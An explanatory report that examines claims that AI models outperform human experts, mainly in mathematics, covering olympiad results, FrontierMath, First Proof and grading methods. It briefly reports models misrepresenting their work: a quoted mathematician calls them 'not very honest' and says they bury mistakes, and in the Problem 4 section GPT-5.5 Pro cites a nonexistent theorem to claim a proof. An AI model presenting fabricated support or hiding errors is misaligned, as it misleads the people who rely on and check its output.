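# Evidence that AI models outperform human experts in mathematics and ethical advice, and what it does and does not show

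## What does it mean to say that an AI model outperformed experts?

General-purpose AI models have a growing reputation for beating human experts, much of it based on two kinds of claim. Readers have rated a chatbot's ethical advice above that of a newspaper's ethics columnist, and AI systems have solved research problems in mathematics, some of them open for decades. Summarizing either claim as "outperformed experts" leaves out which system did the work, who the experts were and how anyone decided who had done better.

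A general-purpose model is one that its developer trained for many kinds of task. OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models, for example, can each write code, draft letters and attempt proofs. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, by contrast, do only mathematics. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI theorem proving, reports that these two systems together scored 28 of 42 points on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

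Even tests of general-purpose models differ in what they evaluate. A tester can ask the bare model each question once and use its answer, or run a harness, which is software that calls one or more models many times, splits up the problem and checks the work. First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on problems they have solved but not published, accepts both. In its October 2026 round, running one harness on ten problems cost $1,888, while calling GPT-6 Astra once per problem cost $36.

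A mathematician can also steer the model, choosing the approach and sending it back when it goes wrong. After First Proof's informal opening round, Harvard FAS, the university's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, reported that it was sometimes hard to tell how much the AI had done alone and how much mathematicians had coaxed out of it. Volunteers who kept a wiki of AI work on the problems of Paul Erdős tried to separate the two. By the end of June 2026 they listed 57 problems under AI working alone with no comparable earlier literature, and 116 under human–AI collaboration, by the count in *From Solvers to Research*. (Neither number is a success rate. The wiki includes partial and incorrect results, and it gives no total of problems attempted.)

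A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. Researchers often report pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. On the 244 test problems of miniF2F, a collection of competition and course-level theorems, the specialized system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 scored 88.9% with k set at 8,192. A large k can raise the score considerably. If a model has a 5% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in 64 is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. This figure fairly describes what the model can do if a quick and reliable method, such as a proof checker, can identify a correct attempt. Without such a method, a person would have to read the 64 proofs, about 61 of which would be wrong on average.

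### Which experts?

Sometimes "expert" just means a person with credentials, such as a doctorate or a relevant job. Testers can recruit such people and measure a human baseline, the score that people reach on the same tasks under stated conditions. The conditions matter as much as the score. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, reports should give the number of participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and any important difference between their test and the model's. Reports often omit such details. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring) for models that interpret images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit.

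Solving a famous open problem meets a much higher standard, because the best people in the field who tried have all failed. The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof found with Claude, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported machine checks that confirmed it. Solving a lesser-known open problem is weaker evidence, since some remain open mainly because nobody has tried to solve them.

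The expert being compared with the model may also be the person who wrote the reference answer. First Proof's contributors have already proved all ten of their own problems, so a model may find a neater proof or find one faster, but it cannot solve more of the problems than they did.

Many people have credentials in ethics, but the field has no agreed ranking of them and no open problem whose solution would settle who is best.

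### Five ways to judge an answer

The simplest way to grade a model is against an answer key. A high score shows that the model's final answers match the key, but not how the model reached them. Keys can also be wrong. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) identifies an error in a published benchmark problem, which gives the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. The formula swaps x and u, so a key copied from it would mark a correct answer wrong. With n = 1, the printed formula gives x = 2, u = 1 and y = 5, which makes the left side of the equation 28 and the right side 40. Swapping x and u gives x = 1, u = 2 and y = 4, which makes both sides 16.

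An answer key is also a weak test of a proof because a flawed argument can reach a correct conclusion. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a system called Ansatz achieved nine full solutions and one partial pass on the ten problems in First Proof's second batch. Its grading sessions compared Ansatz's conclusions with the published answers and with summaries of referees' reports. The systems that First Proof itself tested needed referees to accept their whole argument.

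Expert referees do read the whole argument. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe sending each solution to two or three specialists, who graded it on a four-step scale from "essentially flawless" to rejection. A pass means that the specialists found no serious gap in the proof, though they may have missed one. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes current models as often wrong but confident, and quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt as saying that they "are not very honest." It also notes that they can bury a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation.

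Referees also disagree with one another. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a test for proof-checking software built from First Proof's 39 refereed solutions. The researchers first dropped one system's entries, which were full of errors, leaving about 30 solutions. They then dropped every solution on which the referees had not agreed, leaving 16.

A blind rating is less demanding for judges, who read an answer without knowing who or what wrote it and either score it or say which of two they prefer. A win shows that these judges liked the text better. Hiding the author removes prejudice for or against machines, but judges still respond to length, polish and warmth. Someone who asks whether to report a brother's tax fraud may well prefer the more soothing reply, even though it may be bad advice.

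A rubric is a list of weighted criteria that directs the judge to look for particular things. One for the tax-fraud letter might give three points for considering the brother's employees and two for mentioning the writer's own legal position. A high total shows that the answer meets the rubric's criteria, but those criteria may not cover enough. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) notes that scoring often covers only a fraction of a piece of work, such as whether a script runs but not the state in which it leaves the computer system. Marking open-ended answers is also slow, so testers often give the rubric to a model judge, an AI model that grades in place of a person. The judge's mistakes then affect the score too.

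*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one "exhaustively checked at the level of the foundations of math" and the rules of logic, generally by computer. In Lean, the language that most current AI work uses, a core program called the kernel checks the proof. If the kernel accepts it, the formal statement is true, given Lean's axioms and a sound checker, but that statement may not express what the mathematician meant.

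According to the extreme value theorem, a continuous function f on a closed interval reaches a maximum, meaning there is a point c such that f(x) ≤ f(c) for every x. If "for every x" comes first, the statement becomes "for every x, there is a c such that f(x) ≤ f(c)". This version is trivial because c can be x itself, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

Faulty statements are common enough to affect scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five widely used Lean benchmarks and their offshoots, which contain about 10,000 problems, many of them near-duplicates. They found 398 defects that a machine could certify, such as theorems with a counterexample or with contradictory assumptions. Using a model as a judge only partly solves the problem. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) found in *The Faithfulness Gap* that model judges caught 63.3% of the formal statements that no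 longer matched the original meaning.

The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises readers to run tests on AI-written Lean code before trusting it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) applies these tests to Alpöge's proof: experts had vetted the statement, the code compiled, comparison tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Some other Lean code does not cover the main result of the paper it accompanies. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quotes the Xena post's count of 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code. In around 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did.

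### From a score to reliance

Even if the judging is sound, a higher score on a test does not by itself show that a model should be relied on. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives the general form of the argument as M ∧ A → I, where a measurement together with some assumptions implies an inference. For a claim about outperforming experts, the steps and their assumptions are roughly as follows.

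1. The model scored higher on these questions, so it would score higher on others like them. This assumes a fair and large enough sample of questions, and no contamination, meaning that neither the questions nor their answers were in the model's training data or search results. Ten problems is a small sample. A system that solves 70% of such problems in the long run will get nine or ten out of ten about 15% of the time.

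2. It would score higher on such questions, so it is better at the task. This assumes construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability that its makers say it measures. Nobody can measure mathematical reasoning directly, as one measures height, so *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) looks for agreement among different tests of it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) adds the question of whether a test covers all the important parts of the ability. First Proof covers proving, and Abouzaid and colleagues say they have no concrete way yet to test for interesting new conjectures or useful definitions. For ethical advice the ability would be moral competence: giving sound answers because of the considerations that make them sound, and doing so reliably. Readers' preferences are a long way from that.

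3. It is better at the task under test conditions, so it will be better in an actual workplace. This assumes transfer, the carrying over of test performance to work or decisions outside the test. The product in use may differ from the model that someone tested, the requests may be messier, and the people who review its output may not catch its errors.

4. It does better work there, so people should rely on it. This assumes that the gains outweigh the cost of the mistakes, that the mistakes do not fall unfairly on some groups, and that wide use does no damage of its own.

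Evidence on the early steps is mixed, even for a much-studied benchmark. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, with new pictures, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. This is more reassuring for comparisons between models than for comparisons with people, because a model whose score drops on new questions can fall below a person whose score holds steady.

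Good evidence for each step of an argument may still not support its conclusion. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) imagines one study of a model answering legal questions about a text it has been given, and another of lawyers reviewing memos drafted with a search tool. Both studies can be sound, but the first result can't serve as a premise for the second because the system, the material and the outcome are all different. Reynolds also cites a real case in which vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented facts or sources) based on how they had built them, and a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

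A model can also outscore an expert on a test with no flawed questions and still be less useful at work. Suppose an engineering firm gives 100 calculations to a model and to its senior mathematician. The model gets 90 right and 10 wrong. The mathematician gets 80 right and 2 wrong, and leaves 18 blank because she is too unsure of the answers. At a point per right answer, the model wins by 90 to 80. In the firm's daily work, however, a right answer saves one hour, a blank loses no time because a colleague picks it up, and a wrong answer takes ten hours to find and undo. The mathematician therefore saves the firm 80 − 20 = 60 hours, while the model's total is 90 − 100 = −10, a loss of ten hours. The model would come out ahead only if a wrong answer took less than an hour and a quarter to fix.

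The firm's test gave zero for both a wrong answer and a blank. *From Solvers to Research* reports that First Proof's organizers addressed this problem in their October 2026 round, where an incorrect proof could lose points for correctness, while a blank or a result openly presented as partial scored zero.

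## How well do models do on graded tests of advanced mathematics?

By autumn 2026 the best general-purpose models had earned full or nearly full marks on several well-known mathematics tests, ranging from school olympiad problems to questions that can take a specialist days. Scores are much lower on one test that requires complete graduate-level proofs, although its latest results date from July and cover slightly older models.

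### The International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for students under 20. Participating countries propose problems and a jury picks six. Contestants write full proofs over two days, and graders give up to seven points per problem, for a maximum of 42.

Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI first reached the gold-medal standard at the IMO in July 2025, scoring 35 points each, according to Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026). The IMO's committee graded Google's solutions. OpenAI had not officially entered and had three former medalists grade its solutions, according to GDN Online. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, as saying that the organization could not validate the methods, including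 how much computing the models used and whether people had helped. About 10% of the human contestants won gold that year, and Dawn reported that five of them scored 42, higher than either model.

A year later, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (known in English as RedNote), announced that their AI systems had earned perfect scores at the IMO, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Companies received the problems only after the human contestants had finished, and had to submit solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the rules banned human intervention and that its solutions went to the IMO's organizers for grading.

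Anthropic also reports its own test of Claude Opus 5, run outside the official process. The model wrote four solutions to each of the six problems, with no tools or harness. Three other models graded all 24 as correct, using rubrics that a model had written and Anthropic had checked against public solutions. Human experts then marked one solution per problem, chosen in advance, and gave each 7 out of 7. The human marking matters because models are poor at spotting bad proofs, as discussed below.

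A model that scores 42 ties with the seven best of the 666 students who competed in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the cutoff for gold was 29. Scores vary widely even within a very strong team. The Olympiad's *Team Score Distribution* (2026) shows that the second-placed US team had two members with 42 points and one with 21.

These contestants are experts at contest problems, not at research mathematics. Kevin Buzzard, a professor at Imperial College London, recalled arriving at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal and being "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there," as Scientific American reports. Unlike olympiad contestants, research mathematicians have no guarantee that somebody has already solved their problem or that a student could solve it in an afternoon.

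### Graduate-level proofs

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 245 proof problems. Of these, 200 are undergraduate problems from course exams and textbooks. The other 45 come from graduate textbooks, a contest for college students and the qualifying exams that PhD students must pass before going on to a thesis. People with PhD-level training checked the problems and reference solutions.

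The best model, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, scored 64.5% on the undergraduate problems and 48.9% on the harder ones. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59.0% and 40.0%. Some models did far worse on the harder problems, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which dropped from 46.5% to 17.8%. GPT-5.5's proofs failed most often because it chose a wrong approach or misread the problem (41 of 94 failures). Another 26 failed because of faulty reasoning steps.

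Kong and colleagues had models attempt each candidate problem and dropped those where the proofs consistently passed an automatic check. The remaining problems are hard for models, so the 48.9% score probably understates how well a model would do on a qualifying exam taken straight from a university. They tested only models, so there is no score for doctoral students, the natural human comparison.

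The grading also affects the score. Marking thousands of proofs by hand would take too long, so Kong and colleagues trained a model on about 2,000 expert annotations to do it. This grader checks each proof eight times and passes it only if no check finds a serious fault. On 94 proofs not used in its training, it accepted 79% of the valid ones and rejected 85% of the invalid ones. If those rates hold across the whole test, a model that correctly proves a share p of the problems would score about 0.79p + 0.15(1 − p). A score of 48.9% would then correspond to p ≈ 53%, and a score of 64.5% to p ≈ 77%. This correction is rough because the sample is small and Kong and colleagues picked those proofs for being hard to judge.

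Models that haven't been trained to grade proofs are worse at it. Kong and colleagues gave models 888 AI-written proofs that experts had already marked. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the valid proofs but also 62% of the invalid ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the three judges on Anthropic's olympiad panel, accepted 51% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 was stricter, accepting 27% of the invalid proofs, but it also rejected 21% of the valid ones, nearly always for trivial omissions or matters of notation. Anthropic's judges used rubrics and all three had to agree, which should help. Still, a perfect score from model judges is weak evidence until a person has read at least some of the proofs.

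*FormalProofBench* (2026) avoids the problem in another way, by requiring formal proofs in advanced undergraduate and graduate mathematics. *MA-ProofBench* (2026) covers only mathematical analysis, with 100 textbook exercises and 100 problems from PhD exams.

### How a theorem becomes a question

Research papers contain a lot of hard mathematics, but most of the difficulty is in the proofs, which are slow to mark. *RealMath* (Zhang, Petrui and colleagues, 2025) instead extracts questions that a program can mark. A model selects the theorems in a paper that state one exact result and rewrites each as a question. The model being tested gets the question and the text of the paper up to the theorem, and its answer has to match the published result.

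One theorem, for example, gives the number of triangles in a Peisert graph, a type of network with q points. The question is what that number is as a function of q, and the answer is q(q − 1)(q − 5)/48.

Rewriting a theorem as a question can introduce errors. Zhang and colleagues illustrate their method with a theorem that counts the "shallow, 123-avoiding centrosymmetric permutations" of the numbers 1 to n. For even n, the count is n²/4 + 1. Their printed question omits the word "shallow", which changes the answer. For n = 4 the formula gives 5, but six permutations meet the remaining conditions: 2143, 2413, 3142, 3412, 4231 and 4321. (3412 is not shallow.) A model that answered the printed question correctly would therefore be marked wrong. The error may be only in the paper's summary of the example, and a model that had the surrounding text might guess what the question meant.

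Few theorems can become questions of this kind. Zhang and colleagues extracted 14,747 theorems from 3,922 papers. Of these, 407 had a single exact answer, and 280 (under 2% of the total) survived the later steps. Inequalities don't qualify because a model can reply with a weaker bound that is also true. Theorems that are interesting only for their proofs don't qualify either. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a paper proving that P ≠ NP, a famous conjecture in computer science, because anyone could guess the answer if it were a test question.

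In 2025 the best model on questions from mathematics papers, OpenAI's o3, got 49.1% right. Scores on such tests have risen quickly since then. On the 49 problems from June 2026 in ArXivMath, a newer test based on the abstracts of recent papers, Anthropic reports 90.8% for Claude Opus 5, without tools, and 86.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The only human comparison is with the people who wrote the papers. Their job was much harder because they had to think of the statement and prove it, while the model is told what to find and only has to give the answer.

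### One hundred questions from 49 mathematicians

In June 2026, Ruhr University Bochum announced in a press release, *Large Language Models Solve High-Level Math Problems*, that 49 mathematicians had set AI models 100 problems and that only two remained unsolved. The release is based on *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026). Most of the problems come from a three-day workshop at a Max Planck Institute in Leipzig. Each problem builds on public research but does not appear in it, and has a definite answer that its author already knew. One is to count the orderings of the numbers 1 to 20 that avoid two particular patterns and have exactly 30 pairs in the wrong order.

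"Two unsolved" means that no model got those two questions right in any attempt. The count pools 76 attempts at each question by 12 models, counting special high-effort modes as separate models. Ten models tried each question once, then three models tried 20 times each, and then two models tried three times each, not counting reruns after errors. Individual models did much worse on a single attempt. In the first round, GPT-5.5 solved 44 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro 15, Claude Opus 4.7 13, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 10 and Grok 4.3 6.

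In the table below, a model has solved a question if at least one of its attempts in that round was right.

| Round (2026) | Attempts at each question | Most questions solved by one model | Questions no model had yet solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 13 | 10 models, once each | 44 (GPT-5.5) | 41 |
| May 22 | 3 models, 20 times each | 75 (GPT-5.5) | 16 |
| June 2 | 2 models, 3 times each | 88 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 2 |
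| September 28 | 9 configurations of 7 models, once each | 91 (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro) | 1 |

The September result is more impressive because a single model scored 91 with one try. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85 in the same round and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 79.

Repeated attempts helped some models far more than others. In the 20-attempt round, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 44 questions at least once but was right on only 15% of its attempts. For 19 of those questions, it succeeded three times or fewer.

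The rise from 44 to 91 in under five months exaggerates how much the models themselves improved. Contributors could submit a question only if at most three of five current models answered it correctly, which held the first scores down. The models also could not use the internet or run code in May, but most could do both in September. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68 questions without running code, and 90 when it could run code and reason for longer. The questions, though not the answers, had also been online since June.

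Stump and colleagues report no human score, although participants tried one another's questions on the last day of the workshop. The questions range from knot theory to probability, so anyone testing people fairly would have to decide whether to give each question to a specialist or expect one person to answer all 100.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, is probably the best-known graded test of advanced mathematics. Mathematicians wrote the problems specially for it, and all but 12 are private. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1 to 3 run from undergraduate problems to ones that suit an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the number of problems as 295 in the first three tiers and 43 in the fourth.

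A model can reason at length and run code before it submits its answer as a short Python program. The program must output a specific mathematical object, often a whole number or a formula. Other software checks whether the output is right, so nobody has to read the model's reasoning. The model gets one point for a correct answer and none otherwise.

Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro held the record in early 2026 with 31%, or 15 of 48 problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the latest scores, from September: 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1, 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 73.2% for Claude Opus 5. Tier 4 has 41 private problems, so a score of 97.6% means missing one.

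Epoch AI repaired the test between those two dates. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* cautiously assumed that 10% of the problems had errors. An AI-assisted review followed by human checks found errors in 42%. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed seven. These repairs must explain some of the rise since early 2026, but not most of it. Even if all 19 faulty problems were among the 48 and impossible to get right, GPT-5.2 Pro would have solved 15 of the other 29, or 52%.

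According to the same 2025 article, about 20% of FrontierMath was out of reach for the models of the time. Less than a year later, one model had solved nearly all of the hardest tier.

Epoch AI estimates that a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours and that the hardest take several days. These are estimates of effort, not human scores, though teams of people did attempt some of the problems in a 2025 competition. OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems.

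### Right answers from faulty arguments

Most of the near-perfect scores above are for final answers, which a flawed argument can also reach. Suppose a question asks for the smallest possible value of x² + y², where x and y are real numbers and x + y = 2. A solver might argue that x and y are interchangeable, so the smallest value must occur when they are equal. That gives x = y = 1 and the correct answer, 2.

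The answer is right, and a program that checks answers would give full marks. But the argument is invalid, because a symmetric problem need not have its smallest value where the variables are equal. For example, if x and y are not negative and add up to 2, the same argument gives 1 as the smallest value of xy. But 1 is the largest value, and the smallest is 0, for example when x = 0 and y = 2. A valid proof of the original claim uses the identity x² + y² = 2 + (x − y)²/2, where the last term is never negative and is zero when x = y. An olympiad grader would want a proof like this, and would give the symmetry argument few points or none.

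Question writers try to prevent lucky guesses by choosing answers with many digits or complicated formulas, but a model can still find such an answer without a proof. For example, a model that can run code could list the shallow permutations from Zhang and colleagues' theorem for n = 2, 4 and 6, get counts of 2, 5 and 10, and guess the formula n²/4 + 1 without knowing why it is true.

The two ways of grading can also disagree when a solver's argument is sound but the final answer is marked wrong. This can happen because the solver makes an arithmetic mistake in the last line, or because the answer key is wrong, as many of FrontierMath's were.

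In 2025 the gap between the two kinds of score was large. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on new competitions, found that the top models outperformed the top 1% of human participants on the contests it covered. Models scored below 40% on the proofs of that year's IMO. Claude Opus 5's 24 accepted proofs suggest that the gap at olympiad level has since closed for the best models. It is less clear whether it has closed for graduate and research mathematics. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, mathematicians who read some of GPT-5.2 Pro's correct FrontierMath solutions mostly reviewed them positively, but some complained of a lack of precision.

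How well models do depends on what the mathematics is for. An engineer who needs a correct number may not care how the model found it, but a mathematician usually does, since a result without a proof is only a conjecture. *From Solvers to Research* makes the related point that better scores for exact answers, or on a rubric, do not by themselves show that a model can write formal proofs.

### When models score near the top

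Researchers call a test saturated when the best models score so high that their results can no longer be used to distinguish between them. FrontierMath's Tier 4 is saturated or very close to it, since GPT-6 Astra has solved all but one of the private problems, each worth 2.4 percentage points.

Models do nearly as well on the Leipzig questions. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 91 in its ordinary mode and 88 in its more powerful Pro mode. Chance is the most likely explanation for the lower Pro score, as each configuration had only one attempt per question. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro also scored 91, but it and GPT-6 Astra each solved four questions that the other missed.

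When scores are near the top, a wrong answer is also weaker evidence about a model's ability, because the answer key may be wrong. During the later rounds in Leipzig, question writers corrected their own answers to four questions. For three of them, the corrected answer was the one GPT-5.5 Pro had given.

The 2025 forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes another drawback of private tests. Some problems that look hard can be solved without any real mathematical idea. When a model's score rises from 30% to 60%, outsiders who can't see the problems can't tell whether it has learned to do deeper mathematics or has just solved more of these easier problems.

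A saturated test can still show how reliable a model is. GPT-5.5 Pro solved 88 of the Leipzig questions at least once in three tries, but only 69 all three times. The test can also show how much a model depends on running code and how much it costs to reach a given score. It still separates weaker models, such as Gemini 3.8 Flash, which solved 41 of the questions in September.

It cannot show how much further the best models can go. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists an essay by Greg Burnham arguing that new tests will have to drop at least one feature of the classic ones: text only, short tasks, easy grading, or questions that human experts do better. First Proof drops easy grading and uses expert referees. FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI announced in September 2026, drops the questions that experts do better. AI systems must prove or disprove 68 significant problems of Paul Erdős, written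 in Lean, within a fixed budget. All 68 were open in August 2026, so the human score at the start was zero.

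## Can models solve unpublished problems from mathematicians' own research?

First Proof gives AI systems unpublished problems that arose in mathematicians' own research and requires a complete proof for each. This is closer to a research mathematician's daily work than a test with an answer key. In October 2026 the best system solved nine of ten problems, and GPT-6 Astra, called once per problem, solved seven. Referees thought that much of the writing was poor and that many solutions failed to credit earlier work.

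### An open experiment in February

The first of the year's three rounds was informal. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posed ten questions from their own work, in fields from algebraic topology to numerical linear algebra. Each had a human proof of about five pages or less. The group posted encrypted answers online and revealed them about a week later. Until then, anyone could try the questions with any AI system and as much human help as they liked.

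The group chose questions with short proofs because of the limits of the models then available. Most were therefore lemmas, intermediate steps in larger works, and many would not merit a paper of their own. The group also tried about 20 candidate questions on models such as GPT-5.2 Pro. The best public systems struggled with many of them when given only one attempt.

Moskowitz's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* reports that AI systems collectively solved at least six of the ten questions. However, nobody formally graded the answers, and the organizers found some solutions nearly impossible to check. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that AI companies' internal systems, which the companies ran themselves, did far better than their public models.

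### How the graded rounds work

For the June round, the organizers set up a nonprofit foundation, ran every test themselves and recruited 30 referees. Abouzaid and colleagues describe the procedure's six main steps in their June report.

1. Mathematicians submit problems that they have solved but not made public, each with a complete proof of at most eight pages. They also register a statement of the proof's strategy, its novelty and how hard the problem was. They may not discuss the problem with an AI system unless its provider keeps no data.
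2. The contributors try their problems on current models, with a limit of 30 minutes. In April these included versions of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which solved none of the ten problems that made the final list. Two candidates dropped out, one because a model immediately reduced it to a known result and the other because a model found a paper from which the answer quickly followed.
3. An expert referees each human proof, and the organizers pick ten problems that cover a range of fields and difficulty.
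4. The organizers run each AI system on computers that they control. The system receives all ten problems, has 24 hours and gets no further input.
5. Two or three specialists judge each solution without knowing which system wrote it. (In June the solutions had code names such as Ocelot and Badger.)
6. An editorial board turns the referees' reports into one verdict. The organizers then publish the problems, both sets of solutions, the reports and the costs.

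A June solution passed if the board graded it "essentially flawless" or in need of minor revisions. A mathematical gap counted as minor only if the referee was so sure an expert could fix it that nobody would need to review the correction. A correct and comprehensible proof passed no matter how badly it was written.

Only publicly available models, and harnesses built on them, could enter. The organizers turned down offers to test companies' unreleased models, so the results may understate what the leading companies could do at the time. OpenAI and Anthropic donated to the project without conditions, and the organizers took no pay from those donations.

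The rules changed with each round:

| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length limit for the human proof | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the AI systems | Participants | First Proof | First Proof |
| Time allowed | About a week | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Systems tested | Open to anyone | 4 | 5 |
| Referees | None | 30 | 30 |
| Judging | Informal discussion | One of four grades, mainly for correctness | Separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution, with penalties for wrong answers |

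### June: seven problems solved by at least one system

Between them, the four systems passed on seven of the ten problems in June. ProofCouncil, a harness from a team mostly at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, passed on six and cost $3,186. It relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, which passed on five by itself for $117. A harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) also used GPT-5.5 Pro and passed on the same five problems as the model alone, but cost 41 times as much. Princeton's Momus, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on one, but its developers reported technical faults that had corrupted the run.

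Other published counts differ slightly. Scientific American gave ProofCouncil "six or seven" and GPT-5.5 Pro "four to five", because some answers were borderline between passing and failing. First Proof's October press release implies that ProofCouncil solved seven in June. The extra one may be Problem 6. ProofCouncil submitted no answer to that problem because of errors on OpenAI's side, but Abouzaid and colleagues thought it would plausibly have earned the top grade.

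The time a problem took people, or was expected to take them, was a poor guide to whether AI would solve it. Problem 6 came out of four to five months of serious work by two mathematicians, and GPT-5.5 Pro produced an essentially flawless proof for $11. Some of those months presumably went into finding the right statement to prove, which the model was given. The contributors of Problem 10 expected a strong graduate student to need two or three weeks, but no system passed.

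A pass also did not always mean a complete answer. In Problem 3, a total weight of 1 is divided among several coins, each of which lands heads with probability p. The task is to find the values of p for which the heads weigh at least p with probability at least p, however the weight is divided. The value p = 0.4 fails because, with three coins of equal weight, the heads weigh at least 0.4 only if two or more coins land heads, and the probability of that is 35.2%, which is below the required 40%.

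The contributors suspected that every p up to 1/3 works, but had proved this only for values up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil proved that p works when it equals 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for a second family, 2/k with k at least 6, that appeared to be new. ProofCouncil missed a link to a famous conjecture on which the contributors' proof depended. The referees passed its solution, although neither that solution nor the human one settles the whole question.

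### A new argument: Problem 5

Problem 5 can be pictured as a string fixed at height zero at both ends. Its bends tend to smooth out, while random kicks hit it at every point and moment. Wherever the string is exactly at height zero, it also gets an upward push. In the long run, the probabilities of the string's different shapes may stop changing. The problem is to decide whether more than one such stable set of probabilities can exist.

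This is hard because the push is infinitely strong at one height and absent at every other, and standard methods need a force that varies less abruptly. The three contributors took four to five weeks to prove that there is at most one pattern, and the proof required specialists in two areas. It shows, roughly, that strings starting in different shapes become statistically alike over time.

ProofCouncil compared the string with an identical one that gets no push, whose long-run pattern mathematicians already understand. It used the stochastic sewing lemma, a technique for adding up many tiny random effects, to show that the push's total effect is small in a precise sense. As a result, at any time after the start, shapes that have no chance of occurring without the push also have no chance with it. A classical argument then rules out a second long-run pattern.

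The contributors had also used the sewing lemma, but in a different way. ProofCouncil's intermediate result was somewhat stronger than theirs because it holds after any finite time. All three referees rated ProofCouncil's proof essentially flawless, and Abouzaid and colleagues call it "correct and novel."

On its own, GPT-5.5 Pro failed to solve the same problem. At the key point, its supposedly complete proof cited a theorem as true everywhere, but the theorem holds only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions. Ruling out those exceptions was the main difficulty. Someone outside the field could easily have missed the mistake.

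### A problem that defeated every system: Problem 4

Problem 4, contributed by Larry Guth of MIT, is about deforming one four-dimensional box so that it covers another. One may stretch, squeeze and fold the first box, but no two-dimensional patch of it may grow in area. A box with sides 1, 4, 4 and 4, for example, can cover a box whose sides are all 2 if one doubles the short side and halves the other three. A 1 × 4 face becomes 2 × 2, which has the same area, and a 4 × 4 face shrinks to 2 × 2.

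In this example the first box is thinner than the second in one direction but much larger in the others. Guth asked for a proof that if the first box's shortest side is much shorter than the second's, then either the product of its two longest sides or its volume must be large relative to that of the second box. The hard part is showing that no folding gets around this. Guth's main new idea was to cut a flat rectangle out of the second box, cut out everything in the first box that lands on it, and study the holes that remain.

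No system had this idea, and the four failed in different ways:

- ProofCouncil went beyond the existing literature and said clearly that it had not finished. It reduced the problem to a complicated inequality, but gave no reason to think that the inequality was true. This attempt cost $951.
- UCLA's harness proved a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts.
- GPT-5.5 Pro attributed a theorem to one of Guth's earlier papers that was essentially the result it had to prove, and deduced the answer from it. The paper contains no such theorem.
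- Momus stated two false inequalities on its first page. If one doubles every side of both boxes, the left side of each inequality grows 16-fold and the right side 32-fold, so neither can hold in general.

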